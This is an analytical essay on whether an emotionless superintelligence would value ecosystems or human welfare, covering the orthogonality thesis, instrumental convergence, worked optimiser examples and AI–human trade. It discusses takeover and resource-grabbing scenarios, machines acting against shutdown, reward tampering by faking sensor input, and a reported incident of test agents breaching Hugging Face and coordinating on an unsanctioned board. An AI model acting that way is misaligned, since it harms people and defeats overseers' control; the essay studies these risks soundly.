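# Would an intelligence without emotion value nature or human welfare?

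## The claim and what it means

People who write about AI often claim that a highly intelligent machine without emotions would not care about ecosystems or people for their own sake. The claim appears in popular writing and in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want. On this view, the machine might protect a forest or a city to serve some other purpose, but it would not mind losing either. Most people who make the claim take it as a warning that such a machine, given enough power, could destroy a great deal without malice.

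The best-known early form of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the danger, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had mastered molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, and could therefore rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal. This would kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote, unless the AI specifically took into account what happened to existing life and people. The chapter's often-repeated remark is that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you" but has another use for the atoms in your body.

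Yudkowsky attributed the harm in the story to a goal that leaves out living things, not to missing emotions, at least not directly. Hatred would add nothing to the harm. In the same chapter, he warned against generalizing about what "AIs" will want, since two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. A claim about every emotionless machine goes further than he did in 2008.

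Other writers attribute the danger to AI's lack of emotion. Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, made this argument in *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, published in The Conversation in July 2023. He argued that AI lacks emotion entirely and that emotion is crucial for making decisions, so a machine with intelligence but no empathy or moral compass is "the perfect psychopath". Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, similarly argues that AI feels nothing for others and also lacks the fear for itself that restrains human sociopaths. According to the review *Artificial consciousness*, some roboticists work from the related hypothesis that a robot can behave ethically toward people only if it can empathise with them. The claim that AI is dangerous because it lacks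 feeling goes beyond Yudkowsky's warning, and it could be wrong even if the warning is right.

### The terms

*Intelligence* here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A navigation program that finds a way round a closed bridge has a little of this skill. The definition does not include kindness or wisdom, because including them would settle the question in advance.

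A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a machine might calculate the digits of pi with no further purpose. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. The same machine would seek electricity because it needs power to calculate.

An agent has *intrinsic concern* for something when it cares about that thing for its own sake. Parents usually have it for their children, but a farmer who protects bees only to get the orchard pollinated does not have it for the bees. *Intrinsic value* is the worth a thing is said to have in itself, whether or not anyone cares about it. Someone who thinks the world would be worse without a beetle species that no one will ever discover is attributing intrinsic value to that species.

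People often confuse concern for something with that thing's intrinsic value, which makes the claim hard to assess. Concern is a fact about the agent, while intrinsic value, if there is such a thing, is a fact about the forest or the beetle. A machine could care about something worthless, like the one Bostrom imagines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It could also be indifferent to a forest that has great intrinsic value.

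An *optimiser* is a system that picks the action that scores highest on some measure, called its *utility function*. For example, a delivery program might score every route by travel time and send the van down the quickest. Yudkowsky's chapter uses the broader term "optimization process" for anything that steers the future into a small target region out of a vast number of possibilities. This includes natural selection, which has no mind but produced wings.

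### Three things that go by the name of emotion

"Emotion" causes more trouble than any of these words, because people use it for at least three things.

One is *feeling*, the conscious experience of an emotion, such as the ache of grief. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) distinguishes consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be the creature, from sentience, which also requires that some of its states feel good or bad. Feeling requires consciousness, and the feelings that matter most to the claim, such as pity and dread, also require sentience because they feel good or bad.

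Another is a *functional emotion*, an internal state that guides behaviour in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not anything is felt. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot, the iCub, that moves more cautiously and cuts back on some activities as its battery drains. The caution arose because an empty battery would stop the robot finishing its task, and nobody had programmed in a state labelled "anxiety". *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, that correspond to concepts such as "calm" and "desperate". Artificially strengthening some of these patterns shifted the model's stated preferences. The researchers call the patterns and the behaviour they influence functional emotion, and stress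 that it does not imply any subjective experience.

The remaining sense is much thinner and means only *ranking* some outcomes above others. Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human player, does this. It looks ahead through possible lines of play, scores the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. In that sense it prefers winning to losing, and it acts on the preference very consistently. As far as anyone knows, it feels nothing. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an essay from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that Stockfish is neither happy nor sad, and that no one had to build pleasure or pain into it to make it win.

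We can be fairly confident that a machine can rank outcomes without feeling anything, although nobody has a test that would settle what a machine feels. An "emotionless" machine must still rank outcomes, because otherwise it would have no basis for doing one thing rather than another. It must instead lack feelings, functional emotions, or both. Many writers do not say which they mean, even though it makes a large difference.

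### Three versions of the claim

People who agree that an emotionless intelligence would not care about nature or human welfare may be agreeing to quite different things.

- Version A: without emotion, a mind would value nothing.
- Version B: without emotion, a mind could have goals, but none of them would be for nature or people unless someone put them there.
- Version C: an emotionless machine would probably lack such concern in practice, given how people are likely to build it.

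Version A is the boldest, and it has some respectable support. The usual evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who made ruinous choices after brain damage had blunted their emotions. Damasio and Kingson Man have also proposed machines that regulate their own internal condition, as a body regulates its temperature. They think such machines could acquire a source of motivation, something like what feelings provide for living things.

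A contradicts B. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky, restating the 2008 remark that the economist Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, says this machine could harm you without hating you, because leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. But a mind that values nothing does not value paperclips either, so it has no reason to take anyone's atoms, gather resources or resist being switched off. If A is true, an emotionless machine would do nothing. The standard warning is sound only if a machine can pursue a goal without emotion, which would make A false.

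Thierry's article contains both ideas. Its premise, that decisions depend on emotion, belongs with version A, but its main example does not. Thierry imagines asking a powerful AI to solve the climate crisis, and suggests that it might begin by drastically reducing the human population. The AI in this example makes decisions very effectively, but the aim people gave it does not include sparing them.

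A defender of A could answer that the paperclip maximiser ranks paperclips highly but does not really *value* them, because nothing can matter to a machine without feeling. This position is coherent and perhaps correct, but it no longer conflicts with B, because it concerns what counts as "valuing" and not what the machine does. The machine would make paperclips either way, so anyone who wants to know what an emotionless machine would do to a wetland or a town needs to know what it ranks highly.

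Yudkowsky and Soares make the case against A more fully by describing a mind with two hundred odd wants, including tastes for a not very human kind of symmetry and for computer code that uses memory elegantly. It adds them all into a score and does whatever it expects to score best. When a plan fails, it revises its predictions and need not feel painful disappointment. They do not forecast that real machines will work this way. The example only has to be possible, and nothing in it looks impossible. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a related conclusion from political philosophy. They argue that a system with no conscious experience could in principle have a sense of justice and a "conception of the good", John Rawls's term for a person's view of what is worth pursuing in life. They doubt that either would emerge on its own and think someone would most likely have to design for it, which is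 close to the spirit of B.

The forum post *A Primer On Risks From AI* also makes essentially the same claim as version B. It argues that a machine that never went through the evolution that gave humans their altruism would still have goals, but would not automatically respect ours. Version B is still a strong claim, because it allows only one way for an emotionless machine to acquire concern for people.

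Version C is more modest, and much of the serious literature supports C rather than B. Bostrom concludes that we cannot assume a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) will have benevolent concern for others. He thinks it might be possible to build one that does, through deliberate effort, but that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi is no less possible and probably easier to make. This judgement about likelihood and engineering could hold for one way of building machines and not for another, and Bostrom made it in 2012, well before companies began training their leading systems on enormous quantities of human writing.

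### Nature and human welfare are separate objects of concern

All three versions mention nature and people in one breath. A mind could value either without the other.

Thierry's climate machine shows one half of this. If its final goal really were to restore the atmosphere and the living world, people would be the source of the problem. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another essay from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a milder case, in which an AI somehow acquires a drive to preserve its natural environment, humans included. Human conservationists might want to alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat their way through living animals, so that it caused less agony. An AI with its own tastes might similarly preserve humanity in an edited form, with music or loneliness taken out. People would survive, but nothing would protect their welfare as they themselves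 understand it.

A machine could also value human welfare without valuing nature. It would keep rivers clean and pollinators alive only as long as people depended on them. If it found a more efficient way to keep everyone fed and content, it would have no reason to preserve the rivers or wild pollinators. Like many humans, it would probably also want to exterminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes, and would do so without hesitation.

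An argument that an intelligence without emotion would value nature therefore does not show that it would value human welfare, or the reverse. For example, an opinion piece in Merion West disputes the view that a machine would have little need for nature. It argues that a human-level AI would prefer a stable, biodiverse planet full of renewable resources, and would want to protect it from anyone who might destroy it, including humans. Even if that is right, the AI would have only an instrumental reason to protect nature, lasting as long as the resources were useful, and it would also have a reason to act against people.

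### The argument for version B

Version B is the most worth testing because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. The reasoning behind it has the following steps.

1. The machine is highly intelligent and has no emotions.
2. Intelligence alone does not supply intrinsic concern for nature or for people.
3. In humans, emotion supplies that concern.
4. Nothing else would supply it in a machine, short of someone putting it there.
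5. Therefore the machine has no intrinsic concern for nature or for people unless someone has put it there.

The first line is a stipulation, and the last is the conclusion. The premise about intelligence closely resembles the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

The conclusion follows logically without the premise about humans, but that premise explains why emotion is relevant and makes premise 4 more plausible. If people care about one another and about whales only because of what they feel, it is hard to see what would make an unfeeling machine care. But if human concern comes partly from reasoning about right and wrong, a machine that reasons well might come to care too, which would cast doubt on premise 4.

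The word "emotion" also has to keep the same meaning from the first line to the third. Suppose human concern comes from the functional side of emotion, such as the way pity redirects attention and changes priorities, and the felt quality is incidental. A machine could then have those functions without feeling anything, so it might still care even though it would count as emotionless by one standard.

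"Unless someone has put it there" could refer only to deliberate design, or it could also include accidents of training. Bostrom has deliberate construction in mind. But training can leave a machine with preferences that nobody chose. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a machine keeps a taste for elegant code from a time when it helped with some other goal. Training might also leave some regard for people by accident, particularly when the training material is human writing. B has real content only if "put it there" means deliberately, because otherwise it means little more than that concern has to come from somewhere. On the deliberate reading, a single machine without emotions that picked up intrinsic concern by accident would refute B.

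## How an optimiser treats what its goal leaves out

To make a decision, an optimiser lists the actions open to it, predicts what would follow from each, scores the predicted outcomes with its utility function, and takes the action with the highest score. Since predictions are rarely certain, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results to get the action's *expected utility*. Suppose a company's planning program predicts that draining a marsh would earn 500 units of profit, but calculates a one-in-ten chance of a flood that would cost 1,000. It subtracts 100 for the flood, which leaves an expected utility of 400. If no other action scores higher, the program drains the marsh.

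The flood counts because it would cost the company money. It might also drown herons, or people in a village downstream, and a good program could predict both. Neither would affect its decision unless it also affected profit, for example through a fine. The program doesn't aim to harm herons, but it would sacrifice any number of them for the smallest gain in profit because its goal gives them no value.

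### A forest of 100 hectares

Imagine an optimiser that controls 100 hectares of forest. It keeps r hectares standing and clears the rest, and each cleared hectare yields 10 units of output. If output is all it scores, its score is

10 × (100 − r)

Every hectare it keeps costs it 10 units, so it keeps none and scores 1,000.

Now suppose that standing forest cools the optimiser's machines, which then produce more. The first few hectares help most, so let the cooling be worth 40 times the square root of r. The score becomes

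10 × (100 − r) + 40√r

The derivative of the score, −10 + 20/√r, measures how the score changes as the optimiser keeps a little more forest. While it is positive, keeping more forest raises the score. It falls to zero when √r = 2, so the score is highest when the optimiser keeps 4 hectares. It then gets 960 units from the cleared land and 80 from the cooling, a total of 1,040.

Then someone offers it a refrigeration plant that does the same cooling for 30 units. With the plant running, the trees add nothing to the score, so the optimiser clears the last 4 hectares and scores 1,000 + 80 − 30 = 1,050, a gain of less than one per cent. It would have done the same at any price below 40. If a partial substitute halved the value of the trees' cooling, to 20√r, the optimiser would keep only 1 hectare.

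Suppose instead that the forest provides no cooling but has a final value. The optimiser scores standing forest for its own sake, at 100√r:

10 × (100 − r) + 100√r

The derivative is now −10 + 50/√r, which reaches zero at √r = 5, so the optimiser keeps 25 hectares of forest. The refrigeration plant makes no difference because the score counts forest, and the plant supplies only cooling.

This optimiser still clears three quarters of the land. Giving the forest final value protects it from being replaced by a substitute, but not from being cleared when the land has a better use. If new technology raised the yield of a cleared hectare from 10 units to 100, the optimiser would keep only a quarter of a hectare of forest, even though it valued the forest exactly as much as before.

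None of these sums includes a variable for emotion. The term 100√r could come from an engineer, from training or, in a human planner, from a childhood spent among trees, and the arithmetic would be the same. Making the first optimiser regret every felled tree would save none of them unless the regret changed the score. The dispute over version B is about how a term for forests or people could get into the score.

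Real machines may not work quite like this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats it as a substantial assumption that an agent maximises expected utility, and doubts the arguments that any sufficiently capable agent must do so. An agent might also object to an action itself, such as felling trees, whatever the outcome. Tarsney adds that language models are not particularly agentic by themselves, although people can build them into systems that plan and act. The optimiser is a simplified model, but it is the kind of mind the standard warning describes.

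### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The example assumed that the optimiser already had a forest. Bostrom gives a reason to expect that a powerful machine would try to acquire one. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

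The last of these is the most direct threat to habitats. A sufficiently advanced machine could use matter, energy and space for almost any purpose, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal might not limit how much it used. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it valued. An agent that cared only about one small region would still have reason to gather resources elsewhere to plan for that region and defend it. By the same reasoning, a machine devoted to a single nature reserve might strip everything outside the reserve for resources.

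People and wildlife face much the same danger, because both take up land, use water and sunlight, and consist of matter that a machine could use for something else. People face another danger because they might try to switch the machine off, which gives it a reason to act against them even where it has no use for their land.

The philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres (2022) argues in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* that the usual argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction applies equally to the whole biosphere. Torres therefore considers superintelligence an environmental risk and wants a protest movement against it modelled on the climate group Extinction Rebellion. An AI with the goal of curing cancer might convert the planet into cancer laboratories. One with the goal of world peace might launch every nuclear weapon, because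 a lifeless planet would have no wars. Every other species would then die too, although the goal concerned only humans. If we forbade that plan, the AI might lobotomise everyone instead, and Torres doubts that anyone could list every plan that would need to be forbidden.

Torres is right that the argument applies to more than people, but it is less clear that it always extends to the whole planet. Torres also gives the example of an AI that turns the Earth into a giant computer to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A proof came in November 2026, with AI's help, and required far less than a planet's resources. A very hard goal can evidently be achieved with modest resources, though this is weak evidence about a machine with an open-ended goal and the power to take whatever resources would further it.

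AI agents have already shown something like instrumental convergence on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had asked the agents to seek better internet access, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they had worked hard to get it because it might be generally useful to the group. Still, one incident involving one company's agents cannot establish a claim about nearly all possible goals.

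### Doubts about convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow objects that the usual argument confuses what would be useful to have with what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to make it, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by hoarding resources first, because that would delay the milk.

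Gallow then asks what we should expect from a machine if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, such a machine is equally likely to prefer either, so there is no general bias towards survival or resources. Gallow finds three weaker biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

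Even by Gallow's own calculation, a machine making a one-off choice among three actions has at least a 25 per cent chance of taking any given one. That is a large risk if one of the three is to clear every forest on Earth.

Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and how reliably. If one position would let an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the advantage extends in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might roughly do, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But real choices seldom look like this, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Agents with different goals will also want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will want to be able to prevent the few terrible ones,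 while one that likes only a few outcomes will want to be able to bring those about. Tarsney proves that, for this sort of reason, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

The exception is near-absolute power, which is also the case that worries people most. Tarsney argues that the ability to bring about nearly any outcome would tempt most expected-utility maximisers that had a good chance of getting it, unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or could already expect to do very well without it. The thesis might be relatively uninformative in a world of many rivals, where nobody could hope for that much power.

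Other philosophers question particular steps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a machine may not protect its present concern for forests, or its indifference to them, from change. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors. One reason they give is that a state may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. This reply therefore relies on the machine already valuing humans, at least slightly, for their own sake.

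The optimiser in the example would clear the forest even if these doubts are right. It had no general drive for power, but it had a use for the land, and nothing in its score counted against clearing it. Convergence matters when we do not know a machine's goals and want to predict whether it will have any use for the land.

### Would a machine need the living world?

Some people hope that a machine would protect nature because it needed nature. Bostrom accepts that instrumental reasons can produce good behaviour, and that people might arrange things so that a machine could best achieve its own goal by promoting human welfare. But he warns against relying on this. If a machine that calculates digits of pi predicted that destroying humanity would yield more digits than cooperating, it would turn on people at once. The refrigeration plant had the same effect on the forest. Any such hope therefore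 depends on what would happen if the machine found a substitute that took fewer resources.

The hope in Zoltan Istvan's Merion West piece that an AI would want a biodiverse planet is weak by this test. He reasons that any intelligent person would want one, but people need food and air and may enjoy a walk in the woods, while a machine mostly needs electricity and materials. It could get the electricity from the sun and wind without relying on living things, and its solar farms would compete with meadows for light.

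James Lovelock argued that intelligent machines would have a more definite need for humans and other living things. His Gaia theory holds that living things help to regulate the Earth's temperature and keep it fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that intelligent machines, which he called cyborgs, would soon far surpass us. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), an article adapted from the book, argues that they will need "us and the whole organic world" to keep the planet cool against the sun's heat. He therefore expected no war between humans and machines.

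The danger Lovelock had in mind was runaway warming of the oceans. Warmer seas put more water vapour into the air, the vapour traps more heat, and the seas warm further. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C and says that silicon-based intelligence could not cope above it either. To illustrate how life helps, the NZ Herald reports, he compares a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. Life helps cool the whole planet, as the forest in the example does on a smaller scale.

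Lovelock also considered what might replace living things. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019), a profile of him, reports his suggestion that cyborgs might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors to reflect the sun's heat, and might later replace plants with silicon equivalents that generate electricity. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he did not expect the cyborgs to grieve for us. In the adapted article, he says only that the machines will need the organic world "initially at least". That need could last a long time, because nobody has ever run a planet's climate without living things, but it would protect them only until somebody, or something, learned how.

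An optimiser might preserve species for the information they hold, such as the chemistry of a tree frog's skin, which took millions of years to evolve, but only if that information were worth more to it than what it could gain by destroying them. Bostrom points out that in formal models, information is worth only the improvement it makes to an agent's decisions. Suppose each hectare of unexplored forest has a one in a hundred chance of containing an enzyme worth 500 units to the optimiser. That chance is worth 5 units on average, so if clearing the hectare is worth 10, the optimiser would clear it.

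A machine could substitute a copy for the forest by sequencing the genomes, storing the data and felling the trees. The copy would miss a lot, including much of how thousands of species live together, which might take a very long time to record. The bias Gallow describes towards keeping later choices open might also favour keeping the forest, since felling an ancient forest is close to irreversible. This is probably the best reason an indifferent machine would have for leaving some of nature alone, but it is only a reason to wait, and it gets weaker as the machine learns more. A machine that valued knowledge for its own sake might wait longer, but a copy might be enough for it too.

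### Would a machine trade with people?

People, unlike forests, can make deals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs both have more to gain from trade than from war. In their illustrative model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gains 5,000 units once, while ordinary trade gives each side 3 units per round, round after round. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from such an attack, so it has a reason to trade even if it doesn't care about the other side.

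The model depends on people having something to sell for all those rounds, even once machines do every job better. Salib and Goldstein appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a task if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, because steering repair robots would take effort away from the search for primes.

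But unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this could remove the scarcity of time on which the example depends. They accept that if human labour lost its value, an AI's best strategy would again be to seize what people have, though they do not think this loss is inevitable.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that comparative advantage would not protect humans from a superintelligence. It did not save horses from slaughter when cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth the price of its hay. The principle assumes that both parties go on existing, and it does not show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce its energy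 by about one part in 2.2 billion, which he compares to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault might pay $77 for a biscuit he wanted badly enough, but not if he could buy the same one for less. To keep its sunlight through trade, the Earth would have to make better use of it, by the superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could.

A reader's comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano to raise a different possibility, that a superintelligence might care a little about what happens to people. If sparing them required giving up so little, a little concern might be enough. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who is certain of doom, but it depends on the superintelligence caring at least slightly about people for their own sake, which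 trade was supposed to make unnecessary.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, defends the self-interested argument even for an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and may be far too strong for anyone to punish. Such an AI might still leave people enough to live on, just as a tyrant who expects to stay in power does not take everything, because ruined subjects produce less next year. People are better off if they can flee to a rival AI. If the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only enough for their own survival unless it pays in advance. The worst outcome would occur only if the AI were short-sighted and people could neither punish it nor escape.

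This assumes that the AI wants what people produce and cannot get it more cheaply elsewhere. In Thompson's example, people own zinc that the AI needs for paperclips. If the AI could build robots that mined zinc at a lower cost than people do, it would no longer need people to supply it. Patience might then make things worse for people, because a patient AI would be more willing to spend years developing the robots.

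Economists disagree about how long people could stay worth hiring. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that employ both humans and AI, finds that people can remain cost-effective even when AI outperforms human specialists. But their wages must reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing, while still matching what they could get elsewhere. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep some value by deciding what AI systems should aim for, but calls this advantage "strictly provisional".

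Trade would do even less for nature, because a wetland cannot sell anything or bargain. People could protect it by owning it or by asking for its survival as part of their pay, but only while they still had something to bargain with.

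## The orthogonality thesis

The forest optimiser had a planner, which predicted the results of each action, and a score, which ranked those results. Changing the score changed what happened to the trees but left the planning as good as before. The orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about minds in general. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles (hence "orthogonal") on a graph where every point is a possible agent. He holds that "more or less any final goal" could in principle go with "more or less any level of intelligence". The argument for version B relies on something like this for its second premise, that intelligence alone does not supply intrinsic concern for nature or people.

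The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple machine could not hold a very complicated goal in its memory. Bostrom adds that a goal may have to play a part in an agent's decisions before we can say that the agent has it, which also takes processing power. Some goals would also undermine intelligence. For example, a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But these exceptions concern very simple minds and very odd goals, so they don't rule out a highly intelligent machine that is indifferent to wetlands or one that is devoted to them.

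Bostrom's "in principle" limits the thesis to a claim that nearly all of these combinations are logically possible. He adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, such as respect for humans, even for someone who knew how to build one.

### Hume on belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without the help of a desire. He would therefore have rejected the reasoning in an obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not want to destroy a forest because it would come to believe that doing so was wrong.

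Suppose two landowners both believe that the marsh between their farms is the last breeding ground of a rare bittern. One wants the birds to survive and puts up a fence, while the other wants to build houses and drains his side before officials find out. They act in opposite ways on the same belief because they want different things. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Hume's most extreme statement of this point, that someone who would rather let the whole world end than suffer a scratched finger is not going against reason. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and not want to act on any of them.

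Many philosophers think Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, and some hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without being at least slightly motivated to do it. Bostrom therefore describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

- The machine might have other desires strong enough to override the belief. Someone who believes that flying harms the climate may be reluctant to fly, but still get on a plane to see a new grandchild.
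- The machine might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. It could predict exactly which acts people will call cruel, because that helps it to predict people, and never conclude that anything is cruel.
- The machine might be so alien that it has nothing much like a human belief or desire. Hume's question would then not arise, but the machine could still steer the world towards a goal.

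*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that arguments of this kind show only what would follow if a premise were true, and that the premise might well be false. This is a fair objection if the question is what real machines will be like. But Bostrom only needs such a mind to be possible, so one of the three is enough. It is hard to see what would prevent a machine from knowing all about human morality without adopting any of it, since what people think about cruelty is just another fact about people.

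### Intelligence and rationality

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man with what he called Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone would, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a slight headache next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, the agony matters to him as much as it would to anyone else, but he still does not care about the Tuesday after that.

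Parfit thought this preference irrational, and most people would probably agree. Yet the man could be superb at planning, comparing surgeons, rearranging his work and persuading a busy hospital to give him the Tuesday appointment. Bostrom doesn't say whether the man is irrational, only that he need not be unintelligent. Similarly, a machine that turned a rainforest into paperclips might lack something a fully rational agent would have, perhaps even a grasp of objective moral facts, and still be extremely good at making paperclips.

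The orthogonality thesis can seem true only by definition. Yudkowsky replies that a machine able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon ask whether "intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument requires a machine clever enough to escape human control, and they think a machine that clever should also be able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible, as people can. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), accepts that it probably could. But he replies that a machine that wants only paperclips has no motive to change its goal, because changing it would probably mean fewer paperclips.

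### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He mostly leaves moral philosophy aside and asks which systems could exist and which of them people could build.

Armstrong starts by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could have become intelligent. Another agent might have a goal so complicated that it needed twenty years each time to check what the goal was. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, then argues in three steps that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

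#### Ideal agents and physically possible ones

The first step uses AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each moment AIXI receives an observation and a number, its reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and treats each one as a theory of how the world works. Simpler theories count for more. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI uses these weights to average the total reward that the theories predict for each course of action, then chooses the course of action with the highest average.

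Only the reward determines AIXI's goal. AIXI will do whatever makes the reward reading highest, whether that reading comes from a meter that counts paperclips or a satellite that measures forest cover. AIXI predicts and plans the same way in both cases.

AIXI is also impossible to build, since no computer could compute it fully, and even the versions that a computer could run in theory would need impractical amounts of computing power. Armstrong instead imagines an enormous computer outside the universe that predicts the future perfectly and advises an obedient agent inside it. This is no easier to build, but he is only trying to show that great intelligence does not inherently require a particular goal.

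The argument here assumes that we can measure the goal and turn it into a reward. Armstrong openly ignores the difficulties of doing this, which are serious for forests. According to Arbital, AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can only care about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal. An agent of this kind might get its reward more easily by feeding the satellite false pictures than by planting trees. AIXI therefore shows that the same planning can serve any source of reward, but it doesn't quite show that the planner could care about an actual forest. Yudkowsky treats this as a limitation of one design, because the thesis needs only one suitable design for each goal. He says that researchers have specified other ideal agents that can take any utility function.

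Armstrong then moves to agents that could physically exist. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, designing the best real-world machine for achieving some goal G. If it could succeed, that machine is physically possible, even though the designer is not. Someone who denies that it could succeed must say that for some goal G no efficient machine could exist. They must also say that a human society with a million years and huge resources could neither build one nor achieve G efficiently by its own efforts.

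The claim about the society's own efforts is especially hard to believe. A determined country could fell nearly all its trees, or replant them, if it had a strong enough reason. But it would be acting for that reason, so the example shows that intelligence can serve almost any goal and leaves open whether it could have that goal as a final one. Arbital's entry tries to answer this question by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We could work out how to make a great many without special trouble. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that wanted paperclips could ask the same questions and find the same answers without any payment. This is persuasive, since working out how to make paperclips does not depend on why anyone wants them.

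#### Human-level AI

The second step concerns machines about as capable as people and assumes that we could build them. If such a machine had a separate utility function, we could replace that function with another. Armstrong does not rely on this, because neural networks and human beings have no separate utility function.

Armstrong argues that we could probably give a human-level AI any goal that a human has ever had, at the extreme by copying a particular person's brain. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and we could push them further, for example by rewarding a saintly machine for being ever more saintly. We might even copy a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replace that goal with making paperclips, although he admits that this is more speculative.

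Armstrong also suggests building a threat into the machine. One part would measure progress towards the goal and punish or erase the rest if progress was too slow. The rest would be intelligent and would want above all to survive. The machine as a whole would pursue the goal, but its most intelligent part would be doing so to stay alive. Armstrong suggests that a human-like part would soon adopt the goal as its own.

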